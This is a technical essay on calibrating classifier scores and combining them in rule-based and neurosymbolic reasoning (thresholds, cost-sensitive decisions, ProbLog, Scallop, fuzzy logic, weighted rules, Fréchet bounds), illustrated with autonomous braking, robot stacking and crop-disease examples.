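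Lowering the confidence threshold lets a detector find more objects but distorts the calibration measurement. Lane notes that detectors produce many detections with scores near zero, which can dominate the average. With a higher threshold, a detector can reach a low expected calibration error (ECE) by labelling only the easy parts of a scene. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore report ECE together with emission coverage, the share of the scene that receives any label.

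A braking system also needs a probability that the road is clear, which a detector does not provide. When the detector outputs no box, the road may be empty or the detector may have missed a pedestrian. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive this probability from the confidence scores of two detectors. Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.99 to 0.002 for test regions of one fixed size, but for regions of other sizes it performed about as badly as no correction. A rule such as "if there is no pedestrian in the path, continue" therefore cannot take its probability from the calibrated detections alone.

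## Turning a probability into a fact or an action

The simplest way to connect a classifier to ordinary rules is a threshold. For example, the system might give the rule layer the fact "pedestrian" only if the pedestrian score is at least 0.5. Many rule systems treat a missing fact as false, so a score of 0.49 has the same effect as a score of 0.

### What a threshold discards

Suppose a calibrated detector scores 100 frames at 0.51 and another 100 at 0.99. The threshold produces the fact "pedestrian" 200 times. About 50 of these facts are false, 49 of them from the frames at 0.51, but the rule layer no longer has the scores and treats all 200 alike. The problem is worse for rules with several conditions. If "pedestrian" and "in the path" both score 0.51, the braking rule applies, although both conditions are true in anywhere from 2% to 51% of such cases. If both score 0.99, both are true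 in at least 98%.

*Neuro-LENS* (Murtas, Boeva and Tsiporkova) uses yes-or-no facts to find abandoned bags in surveillance images. Pretrained networks locate people and bags and estimate their depth. A symbolic step then derives attributes such as "the nearest person is more than 0.5 units from the bag", which is enough to class the bag as abandoned. Images that match no rule stay undecided. The rules misclassified no test image, but they left 3.5% of images undecided on one dataset and 41% on the other, including half of those with an abandoned bag. The second dataset has only 161 images, about 32 of them for testing, so the absence of errors is weak evidence.

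A yes-or-no fact can also hide a broken detector. *Neuro-symbolic AI for rice disease diagnosis with calibrated attention and rule-aware explanations* (Singh, Singh and Dhelim) checks a network's diagnosis against rules about symptoms. Simple detectors with fixed cut-offs look for those symptoms in the image. The detector for brownish lesions missed all 139 cases in which the disease should have produced them. A rule that requires brownish lesions can therefore never apply, and the rule layer receives no score that would reveal a near miss.

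### Choosing the threshold from costs

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a needless stop, $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed pedestrian and $p$ the probability of a pedestrian. Braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and driving on has one of $p\,C_{FN}$. The car should brake when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

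Choosing the option with the lowest expected cost is standard in decision theory, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applied this principle to classifiers. The cost $C_{FP}$ is how much worse a needless stop is than continuing along a clear road, and $C_{FN}$ is how much worse hitting a pedestrian is than stopping for one.

If missing a pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, the threshold for braking is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This ratio can change with the situation. Hard braking is more dangerous with a lorry close behind, and if the ratio falls to 50, the threshold rises to about 0.02. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own threshold for this reason. Different rules can also need different thresholds for the same concept, because dimming the headlights for a pedestrian has different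 consequences from braking. A system that converts the score into a single fact before any rule uses it applies the same harm ratio to every rule.

At a threshold of 0.001, the car would brake on all 900 frames that the more useful of the two calibrated detectors in the first section scored at 0.022, although only 20 of them showed a pedestrian. Braking is the right decision given how the two errors are weighted, because missing 20 pedestrians is as bad as making 20,000 needless stops. To drive normally, the car needs a detector that scores clear roads below 0.001, and those low scores have to be correct.

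### Calibration at very small probabilities

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculate what miscalibration costs. Let $t^*$ be the cost-based threshold and $c(p)$ the true frequency among cases with score $p$. If $p$ and $c(p)$ lie on the same side of $t^*$, miscalibration costs nothing. If they lie on opposite sides, the average extra cost per case is

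$$(C_{FP}+C_{FN})\,\bigl|c(p)-t^*\bigr|$$

A score of 0.94 with a true frequency of 0.80 therefore doesn't change the braking decision, because the car brakes either way. But suppose 10% of all frames score 0.0005 and 0.5% of those frames show a pedestrian. The car drives on when it should brake, and each such frame does as much harm, on average, as four needless stops. These frames add only 0.1 × (0.005 − 0.0005) = 0.00045 to the expected calibration error (ECE). With 15 equal-width bins, the lowest bin runs from 0 to 0.067, so it mixes scores far above the braking threshold with scores below it.

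*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* proves a general bound. If the penalties for the two kinds of error are scaled to sum to 1, applying the threshold they imply to the raw score adds at most the ECE to the expected penalty, compared with the best decision based on the same scores. With penalties of 1 for a needless stop and 1,000 for the other error, the bound is 1,001 times the ECE. For an ECE of 0.073, the bound equals the penalty for 73 needless stops per frame, while braking on every frame incurs the penalty for at most one. The bound is useful only when the ECE is below 0.001. The paper also shows that, in general, no method can reliably estimate the ECE when scores vary continuously. It proposes cutoff calibration error, the largest average error over any interval of scores, counting all cases outside the interval as zero. This can be estimated from data, but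 at a penalty ratio of 1,000 it would have to be below 0.0005 to be useful, because its bound has an extra factor of two.

For risk-averse applications, Valdenegro-Toro suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the calibration gap in the worst bin. That doesn't help here, because any larger gap at higher scores would mask a gap of 0.0045 near the threshold.

One remedy is to recalibrate the scores and keep the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this is the best decision rule that uses the scores alone. Moving the threshold to the score where the true frequency reaches 0.001 works equally well if higher scores always mean higher frequencies. Both methods require estimating frequencies near 0.001 from a few positive cases. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026), which studies forecasts of continuous quantities, reports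 simulations in which correction could make calibration worse when very few cases lay beyond the threshold. Weakening the correction when cases were scarce greatly reduced the harm.

### How much data a check needs

A team could check the low scores by collecting frames below the threshold and looking for pedestrians in them. If each frame independently shows one with probability $r$, the chance of finding none in $n$ frames is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

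$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001, the team needs about 3,000 frames with no pedestrians. If one frame shows a pedestrian, the team needs about 4,700 frames in total.

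The frames must be independent, and 3,000 consecutive frames at 30 per second cover only 100 seconds of one drive. Each condition that needs its own guarantee also needs its own 3,000 clear frames, so the 32 combinations of five yes-or-no conditions, such as night and wet road, need 96,000. Even a good detector will often fail the check. If the true rate is 0.0005, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no pedestrian in 3,000 frames is 22%.

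The result is an upper limit, which is a poor substitute for the probability. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits may lead to bad decisions later. They recommend a candid estimate that uses all the available information, including what was known before the test. After 3,000 clear frames, the limit is 0.001, slightly above the braking threshold of 1/1,001, so a car that used it as the probability of a pedestrian would brake on every one of those frames.

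### Slowing down, looking again or asking a person

A single threshold forces a decision in every case, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out. A car could instead slow down, take another look or call a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. Under this rule, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, the classifier should abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining, $C_R$.

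Abstaining is cheaper than driving on when $C_R < p\,C_{FN}$, and cheaper than braking when $C_R < (1-p)\,C_{FP}$. The system should therefore abstain when

$$\frac{C_R}{C_{FN}} < p < 1-\frac{C_R}{C_{FP}}$$

With losses of 1 for a needless stop, 1,000 for a missed pedestrian and 0.1 for abstaining, this range runs from 0.0001 to 0.9. If abstaining has the same loss as a needless stop, the range is empty. The lower threshold is a tenth of the earlier one, so checking it takes about 30,000 clear frames.

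The upper threshold of 0.9 looks odd for a car, because at a pedestrian score of 0.85 the car would do no more than slow down. The formula assumes that abstaining carries the same loss whether or not there is a pedestrian, which is reasonable if a reliable person takes over in time. A car that abstains by slowing down can still hit someone. If slowing down leaves 5% of the harm, its expected loss is $0.1 + 50p$, and the upper threshold drops from 0.9 to about 0.018, while the lower one hardly changes.

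In the rice study, the alternative to answering is to send the image to an expert. Singh and colleagues found that answering only when calibrated confidence was at least 0.937 covered 78.9% of the test images with an error rate of at most 1%. A threshold of 0.840 covered 87.1% with an error rate of at most 2%. They chose these thresholds using the test set, so the error rates on new images may be higher. They also suggest sending an image to the expert when the rules contradict the diagnosis. This is a weaker signal than low confidence, since in one of three runs the diagnoses the rules contradicted were wrong less often than those they supported.

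### A robot that looks again

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, Wu and Yu (2025) combine thresholds with a second look in a simulated robot that stacks household objects. They generated 10,047 tabletop scenes with 3 to 10 objects each. A network gives each possible relation a probability, such as "A is on B", "A is left of B" or "A is clear" (nothing is on top of it). The network's ECE was 0.073.

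The system uses different thresholds for labelling relations and for planning. For labelling, each relation has its own threshold, chosen to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The threshold is 0.5 for "on" and 0.3 for "left of", "close to" and "clear". For planning, a relation counts as true if its probability is above 0.7 and false if it is below 0.3. If the probability of a relation that matters to the plan falls in between, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then tries again. Once every relation that matters counts as true or false, an ordinary symbolic planner finds a sequence of picks and places.

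Wu and Yu report an F1 of 0.68 with separate thresholds and 0.28 with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Separate thresholds cannot account for most of this gain. A fixed threshold of 0.3 gives 0.45, and the separate thresholds differ from it only for "on". "On" makes up 1,923 of the 426,222 relations counted, and its F1 is 0.52. Even in an unweighted average of the four relations, changing its threshold could add at most 0.13 to the overall F1. The reported 0.68 is also inconsistent with the reported precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.65, whose harmonic mean is 0.61.

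The robot succeeded in 94% of trials when stacking with two "on" relations, 90% with three, and 88% when it had to clear one object and stack two others. DESPOT, a planner that reasons directly about hidden states, reached 86%, 78% and 76% on the same tasks. Each figure comes from 50 simulated trials. Without the extra looks, the robot's average success fell from 90.7% to 86.0%, or seven fewer successes in 150 trials. That difference could be due to chance if the two versions faced different scenes. In a separate test with five objects, the extra looks raised success from 78% to 88% (39 to 44 of 50 trials).

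The planning threshold had a larger effect.

| Planning threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 82% | 88% | 90.7% | 85% | 78% |
| Extra looks or pushes per trial | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3 |

Wu and Yu attribute the decline above 0.7 to excessive information gathering. They also derive $1/b$ as the best threshold, where $b$ describes how fast success rises with the threshold. They report that this gives 0.73 for their fitted value of $b = 4.73$, close to the 0.7 they used. But 1/4.73 is 0.21, and solving their equation without the final approximation gives about 0.37, so the support for 0.7 comes from the table rather than the derivation.

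### Does a low ECE support the convergence guarantee?

Wu and Yu's main theoretical claim is that good calibration guarantees that the robot soon becomes certain enough to act. Let $U_0$ be the initial uncertainty, $\alpha$ the share of it that each look removes, $\tau$ the planning threshold and $\epsilon$ an upper limit on the ECE. Their theorem states that uncertainty falls below $1-\tau+\epsilon$ within

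$$k^* = \left\lceil \frac{\log\bigl((1-\tau+\epsilon)/U_0\bigr)}{\log(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

looks. The proof assumes that every look removes the same share of the uncertainty, and convergence follows from that alone. The ECE plays no part in the proof. It appears only in the target, where it has the wrong effect. Wu and Yu write that poor calibration increases the number of looks, but a larger $\epsilon$ makes the target easier to reach. With $\tau = 0.7$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $U_0 = 0.5$, the formula gives two looks for an ECE of 0, one for 0.073 and none for 0.2.

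The assumption has some support from 20 simulated episodes, in which each look removed about 29% of the uncertainty. But this uncertainty is calculated from the network's own scores, so it falls when the scores become more extreme, even if they don't become more accurate. A network that grows more confident in a mistake as the camera approaches would also satisfy the theorem's assumption.

A repaired theorem would have to limit the share of false facts among those the planner accepts, and an average ECE of 0.073 is not enough to do so. The ECE could be 0.073 even if 10% of all predictions had a confidence of 0.73 and were all wrong. Wu and Yu's maximum calibration error of 0.142 rules out this case when all relations are pooled, but not for a rare relation such as "on" taken separately. If "on" is as rare in the calibration sample as in the full count, an error of 0.5 on every "on" prediction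 would add only about 0.002 to the ECE.

The results for "on" suggest this is a real problem. If the scores are calibrated, at least half of the "on" relations accepted at a threshold of 0.5 should be true, but the precision was 0.48. Every stacking goal depends on this relation, and Wu and Yu attribute most of the remaining failures to ambiguous "on" predictions.

Repeated looks are another problem because the ECE describes single predictions, while the robot keeps looking until a score leaves the uncertain range. If a false "on" relation has a 10% chance of scoring above 0.7 at each look, and the looks are independent, it has a 27% chance of doing so at least once in three looks. The relevant test would count how many of the "on" facts the planner accepts after its last look are false. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% are false would take about 300 accepted facts without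 an error.

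## Computing with scores in probabilistic and fuzzy logic

A rule layer can also skip the threshold and calculate with the scores directly, giving each conclusion a number. For the braking rule, this number should be the probability that a pedestrian is in the path. Whether it is depends on how the rule layer combines the scores and how well they are calibrated.

### Scores as probabilities of facts

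ProbLog is a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In the following program, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and two rules with the same conclusion mean "or".

```
0.9::pedestrian.
0.8::in_path.
0.3::red_light.
brake :- pedestrian, in_path.
brake :- red_light.
```

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network to supply these probabilities. When the program needs to know what an image shows, it runs the network on the image and uses the softmax scores as the probabilities of mutually exclusive facts such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "background". *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) adds a version that takes a sigmoid score for a single yes-or-no concept such as "red light".

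The 2018 DeepProbLog paper requires only that the output "can be interpreted as a probability", which in practice means the scores sum to one. Softmax ensures this for any logits, so a DeepProbLog program also runs on uncalibrated scores.

### Weighing the possible worlds

Considered alone, the pedestrian rule has two facts, which can be true or false in four combinations, called possible worlds. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the weight of a world is the product of the probability of each true fact and one minus the probability of each false fact.

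| Pedestrian | In path | Weight | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | no |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | no |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | no |

The weights sum to 1, and the rule applies only in the first world, so the probability of braking is 0.72. This calculation is weighted model counting. For a formula $\phi$ over $n$ facts with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it adds up the weights of the worlds in which $\phi$ is true:

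$$P(\phi) = \sum_{\omega\,:\,\phi(\omega)=1}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,\omega_i}\,(1-p_i)^{1-\omega_i}$$

Here $\omega_i$ is 1 if fact $i$ is true in the world $\omega$ and 0 if it is false.

The red-light rule doubles the number of worlds to eight. The program concludes "brake" in the four worlds with a red light, whose weights sum to 0.3, and in the world with no red light but a pedestrian in the path, which has weight 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.504. The total is 0.804. Adding the probabilities of the two reasons to brake would give 0.72 + 0.3 = 1.02, which double-counts the world where both reasons hold.

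Softmax scores need different treatment because exactly one of the classes is true. In the driving example of Manginas and colleagues, the car must brake if there is a red light (probability 0.6) or a car in front (0.8), and the action selector's softmax gives 0.7 to "brake" and 0.3 to "accelerate". The car obeys the rule if it brakes, or if it accelerates when there is no red light and no car in front, so the probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. Treating "brake" and "accelerate" as two independent facts would give 42% of the probability to worlds in which the car does both or neither, and the result would be 0.497.

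### Circuits and shortcuts

Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million worlds, and each further concept doubles the number. Systems such as DeepProbLog therefore compile the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For the braking program, with $a$ for pedestrian, $b$ for in path and $r$ for red light, the circuit computes

$$P(\text{brake}) = r + (1-r)\,a\,b$$

The compiler has rewritten the two rules as "red light, or no red light and a pedestrian in the path". These two branches cannot both be true, so their probabilities can be added, and the facts within a branch are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. Manginas and colleagues explain that compilation takes a lot of computation but happens only once, before the system is in use, and that for each new frame the system only puts new scores into the finished circuit.

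Compilation sometimes fails because the formula behind a conclusion can grow exponentially. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) avoids writing the formula out. Its algorithm splits the calculation into smaller cases and still gives the exact probability.

Scallop, another neurosymbolic language, saves time by approximating probabilities. *Scallop* (2023) describes a setting, $k$, that keeps only the $k$ most probable proofs of a conclusion, where a proof is a set of facts that is enough for the conclusion. Here, "brake" has two proofs: a pedestrian in the path, with probability 0.72, and a red light, with probability 0.3. With $k = 1$ the program gives braking a probability of 0.72, and with $k = 2$ it gives the exact 0.804. The paper recommends $k = 3$ as usually a good choice.

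This shortcut is risky when there are many weak reasons to brake. If ten separate objects each have a 5% chance of being a pedestrian in the path, the probability of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$, but Scallop would return 0.14 with $k = 3$ and 0.05 with $k = 1$. The conclusion would be far too low even if every input were perfectly calibrated.

Scallop also has faster modes that do not track proofs. One uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", which gives 0.8 for the braking program. According to the paper, these values are not true probabilities. Another mode multiplies for "and", adds for "or" and caps the sum at 1, so 1.02 becomes 1, which means certainty.

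### Fuzzy logic and degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic also uses numbers from 0 to 1, but as degrees of truth rather than probabilities. *Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (Hájek, Godo and Esteva, 2013) describes it as a logic of vague statements, which can be more or less true. A person standing a metre from the kerb might be "near the kerb" to degree 0.7, even if the distance is known exactly. "There is a pedestrian" is either true or false, and a probability of 0.7 is a degree of belief in it.

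*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) treats neural network outputs as truth values and combines them with fuzzy logic operators. The paper contrasts this with DeepProbLog, which would treat the same outputs as probabilities. It uses softmax only to make classes mutually exclusive. But it also describes a formula's value as the system's "degree of confidence" in its truth, which sounds much more like a probability.

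There are several fuzzy versions of "and". The table applies three of them to the pedestrian rule and to a longer rule.

| Operator | $a$ and $b$ | Scores 0.9 and 0.8 | Five conditions at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $ab$ | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | $\min(a,b)$ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | 0.70 | 0 |

Calibration does not apply to these results as degrees of truth, because there is no frequency to compare them with. They can be related to frequencies if the inputs are probabilities. Suppose that, among frames with this pair of scores, 90% contain a pedestrian and 80% have the object in the path. Both conditions then hold in at least 70% and at most 80% of the frames. The Łukasiewicz value is the lower limit and the minimum is the upper limit, so neither is a calibrated estimate in general. The product is the true frequency if the two conditions are independent,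 which they often are not, as the next section explains. The minimum is a cautious choice for a rule that triggers braking, and the Łukasiewicz value is a cautious choice for a rule that permits the car to continue.

Rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form can also change its fuzzy value. "A pedestrian is in the path, or something other than a pedestrian is in the path" is logically the same as "something is in the path", which has a score of 0.8. Weighted model counting gives 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8 for both versions. The product operators, whose "or" is $a + b - ab$, give 0.742 for the longer version, and the Łukasiewicz operators give 0.7. Hájek and colleagues point out that formulas equivalent in classical logic always have the same probability but can have different fuzzy values. Two engineers could therefore encode the same traffic law correctly and get different fuzzy values.

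Rules about all objects need particular care. For "for all", Badreddine and colleagues recommend an average that depends on a chosen exponent $p$:

$$1 - \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

Suppose the rule is "every object is outside the path", and it is fully true of nine objects and fully false of the tenth. With $p = 2$, its value is $1 - \sqrt{0.1} = 0.68$, so a threshold of 0.5 would let the car drive on. In probabilistic logic, the value would be 0. A larger $p$ brings the value closer to that of the worst object.

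The tolerance is deliberate, because Logic Tensor Networks mostly use rules to guide training, where a few exceptions in the data should not dominate. Evaluating a fuzzy formula also takes much less computation than model counting. These are good reasons to train a network this way, but the network's output is still not a probability that a braking threshold can use.

### Weighted rules

So far, the rules have had no exceptions. A weighted rule makes the worlds that break it less likely without excluding them. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), which adds such rules to prediction sets, uses the example "a stop sign is octagonal". One network scores "stop sign" and another scores "octagon". Satisfying the rule multiplies a world's weight by $e^w$, where $w$ is the rule's weight.

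Suppose an attacker alters a speed limit sign so that it gets a stop-sign score of 0.9, but the shape network still gives "octagon" a score of 0.

| Stop sign | Octagon | Weight from scores | Rule factor | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | $e^w$ | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| no | yes | 0 | $e^w$ | 0 |
| no | no | 0.1 | $e^w$ | $0.1e^w$ |

Dividing the weight of the stop-sign worlds by the total gives the corrected score:

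$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1e^w}$$

The corrected score is still 0.9 at $w = 0$ but falls to 0.31 at $w = 3$, so the rule corrects the mistake. But if the stop-sign score is 0.999, the corrected score at $w = 3$ is 0.98, and the rule has almost no effect.

With an octagon score of 0, the rule divides the odds of a stop sign by $e^w$, which is about 20 at $w = 3$. A stop-sign score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which the rule lowers to less than even. A score of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1, which the rule lowers only to about 50 to 1. Bringing that score below 0.5 would require a weight of more than about 6.9, and no finite weight can lower a score of exactly 1.

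Calibration can restore the rule's influence. If signs with a raw score of 0.999 are stop signs only 90% of the time, temperature scaling with a temperature of about 3.1 turns 0.999 into 0.9, and the rule can then lower it to 0.31. A larger rule weight would also lower this sign's score, but it would lower the score of a real stop sign too far if its octagon score was wrongly low.

This rule can only lower the stop-sign score, because anything that isn't a stop sign satisfies it whatever its shape. An octagon score of 1 leaves the stop-sign score unchanged. Kang and colleagues therefore also use rules that raise the score, such as "a sign with the word STOP is a stop sign". If the score for the word is 1, this rule raises a stop-sign score of 0.1 to 0.69 at $w = 3$. Either rule helps only if the original score was wrong in the direction the rule corrects. If the stop-sign score was already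 right for signs with a given octagon score, lowering it with the octagon rule makes it worse.

### How input errors reach the conclusion

Small errors in the scores can produce a large error in the conclusion. Suppose a car may enter a junction if the light is green, the crossing is clear and no vehicle is approaching. If the three conditions are independent and each scores 0.936, the probability that all three hold is $0.936^3 = 0.82$. But if each condition holds in only 73.6% of such cases, the true probability is $0.736^3 = 0.40$. Scores that are each 20 percentage points too high therefore make the conclusion 42 points too high. A car that enters whenever the computed probability exceeds 0.5 would enter here, although at least one condition fails in 60% of such cases.

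With five such conditions, the figures are 0.72 and 0.22. Rules that combine hazards with "or" have the opposite problem. Suppose three hazards each score 0.02 but each occur in 5% of cases. The rule gives a probability of 0.06 that at least one is present, but the true probability is 0.14.

How much each input matters follows from the possible worlds. Let $f$ be the probability of the conclusion, and let $f_{i=1}$ and $f_{i=0}$ be its values when fact $i$ is certainly true and certainly false. If the facts are independent,

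$$f = p_i\,f_{i=1} + (1-p_i)\,f_{i=0} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i} = f_{i=1} - f_{i=0}$$

In the braking program, the sensitivity is 0.56 for "pedestrian", 0.63 for "in path" and 0.28 for "red light". If the correct pedestrian score is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the probability of braking drops by 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.112, from 0.804 to 0.692. The red-light score matters least because there is already a strong reason to brake.

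Such a sensitivity always lies between −1 and 1, so the error in the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the errors in the inputs. In the junction example, that sum is 60 points and the actual error is 42.

DeepProbLog already computes these sensitivities. Manhaeve and colleagues attach a list of derivatives to each probability, and the circuit updates both together. In their example, a player wins if either of two coins shows heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red. The network scores "heads" at 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second. The probability of winning is 0.96, with a sensitivity of 0.4 to the first coin's score and 0.05 to the second's. Manhaeve and colleagues use the derivatives to train the network, but an engineer could also multiply each sensitivity by the calibration error of that score to see which correction would change the result most.

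The fuzzy operators respond differently to errors in the scores. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) shows that the minimum has a derivative of 1 for the smaller input and 0 for the larger. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, an error in the 0.9 doesn't change the minimum as long as that score stays above 0.8. The Łukasiewicz operator passes on every error in full while the two scores sum to more than 1. *logLTN* (2023) notes that its gradient vanishes when the sum is below 1. In the junction example, replacing each 0.936 with 0.736 lowers the minimum by 0.2 and the Łukasiewicz value by 0.6, from 0.81 to 0.21.

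Weighted rules can amplify errors, because the final division by the total weight breaks the limit of 1. With an octagon score of 0 and a stop-sign score of $s$, the sensitivity is

$$\frac{e^w}{\bigl(s + (1-s)e^w\bigr)^2}$$

At $w = 3$, this is 2.4 for a score of 0.9 and 19 for a score of 0.999. A system with weighted rules therefore needs its highest scores to be especially accurate, but overconfidence makes those scores unreliable.

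### Calibration measured after the rules

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared Scallop programs with purely neural models. On each task, both kinds of model used the same base network and differed only in the part that turned the network's output into an answer. The ranges in the table cover different values of $k$.

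| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, Scallop | ECE, neural | ECE, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Sum of three digits | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.019 | 0.018–0.019 |
| Sum of five digits | 0.283 | 0.963–0.968 | 0.345 | 0.028–0.030 |
| Count of 3s and 4s among five digits | 0.975 | 0.981–0.985 | 0.021 | 0.014–0.017 |
| Photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.772 | 0.708–0.715 | 0.127 | 0.161–0.177 |
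| Leaf species | 0.863 | 0.809–0.850 | 0.066 | 0.063–0.075 |
| Spoken words | 0.862 | 0.848–0.877 | 0.047 | 0.053–0.087 |

The largest improvement, on sums of five digits, is weak evidence about calibration itself. The neural model had to learn addition from examples and mostly failed, partly because very small and very large sums are rare. With random digits, only one example in 100,000 has a sum of 0. The counting task is a fairer comparison because both models solved it. On that task, Scallop's advantage in expected calibration error (ECE) was less than one percentage point.

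On CIFAR-10, the rules made calibration worse. The Scallop model first scored 11 concepts, such as "is an animal", "has hooves" and "has wheels", and a table then defined each class by the concepts it has and lacks. In this table, a horse differs from a dog only in having hooves, so one wrong concept can change the answer. Some concepts also can't be seen in some images, because every aeroplane counts as having wheels, even in flight with the wheels retracted. Richards and colleagues did not test why the ECE rose, but errors compounding across concepts may be part of the reason. If each of the 11 concepts were independently right 98% of the time, all of them would be right together only 80% of the time.

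The number of proofs had little effect on calibration. When Richards and colleagues reduced $k$ to 1 after training, the ECE did not change on CIFAR-10 and rose by at most 0.002 on sums of three digits. One combination of digits usually has nearly all the probability, so the other proofs add little. In the case of ten faint hazards, by contrast, each proof adds about the same amount.

Another task shows that a calibrated conclusion doesn't imply calibrated concepts. The models had to decide whether a dashed line connected two dots. The ECE was 0.036 for the neural model, and 0.026 and 0.038 for two Scallop models. But the dots and dashes that the Scallop models reported did not match those in the image. The network had learned to signal its answer by switching a single dot on or off in a fixed region. A second rule that used the same dots would have received meaningless scores.

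None of these results isolates the effect of calibrating the inputs. Richards and colleagues trained the networks through the rules, so the rules affected the concept scores as well as combining them. A direct test would be to freeze a trained network, pass its raw and recalibrated scores through the same rules, and compare the calibration of the conclusions.

*I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) comes closer. It varies the temperature in a system that combines several pieces of evidence by probabilistic reasoning. On regulatory compliance data, the ECE was 0.131 at a temperature of 0.8, 0.183 at 1.0 and 0.308 at 1.5. The system was underconfident, so softening its scores made its calibration worse. Accuracy also fell, from 98.5% to 97.0%. Temperature scaling of a classifier's final scores never changes accuracy, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes, so the temperature here probably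 acts before the system combines the evidence. The lowest of the four temperatures gave the best calibration but still left a considerable error, and an even lower temperature might have done better.

*Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to put calibration inside the reasoner. Its system answers questions about photographs, such as "Is there a chair to the left of all other objects?", by turning each one into a logical formula and multiplying concept scores. With a perfect description of the scene, the formulas gave the right answer for 96% of questions. With a real vision network, accuracy fell to 52%, so most of the errors came from perception.

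They then froze the vision network and added a form of beta calibration after each reasoning step. A second network takes the concepts in the question as input and sets the parameters for each step, including a prior probability that the formula is true. With the other parameters at their neutral values, raising this prior from 0.5 to 0.8 turns a score of 0.3 into 0.63. If the vision network often misses "broken" in "broken wooden chair", the calibrator can learn to raise the score for "broken".

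Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 64.65% to 71.99%, while accuracy on open questions stayed at 41.22%. But the error rate rose from 2.21% to 9.20% on the yes-or-no questions that logic and the vision network alone could answer, and answers to related questions became less consistent with one another. The calibrator sees the wording of the question as well as the scores, so it may partly have learned which answers are common for which questions. Amizadeh and colleagues report accuracy and consistency but no calibration error, so it is unclear whether the probabilities themselves improved.

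## When recognised concepts depend on one another

A conclusion drawn from calibrated scores may not be calibrated itself. Suppose that "pedestrian" and "in the path" both score 0.9, and that each condition holds in 90% of the frames with this pair of scores. Multiplying the scores gives a probability of 0.81 that a pedestrian is in the path, which is correct only if the two conditions are independent in those frames. If they are not, the true probability can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9.

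### How far the joint probability can move

Among 100 of these frames, ten have no pedestrian, and in ten the object is outside the path. If these are the same ten frames, both conditions hold in the other 90. If the two groups do not overlap, both conditions hold in only 80.

For any events $A$ and $B$ with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the two cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so $P(A \wedge B) \le \min(a,b)$. The probability of "A or B" is $a + b - P(A \wedge B)$, and it cannot exceed 1, so $P(A \wedge B) \ge a + b - 1$. Together, these limits are the Fréchet bounds:

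$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\ \le\ P(A \wedge B)\ \le\ \min(a,b)$$

For $n$ conditions, the lower limit on the probability that all of them hold is the sum of their probabilities minus $n-1$, or 0 if that is negative. If five conditions each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five hold is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9, while multiplying gives 0.59.

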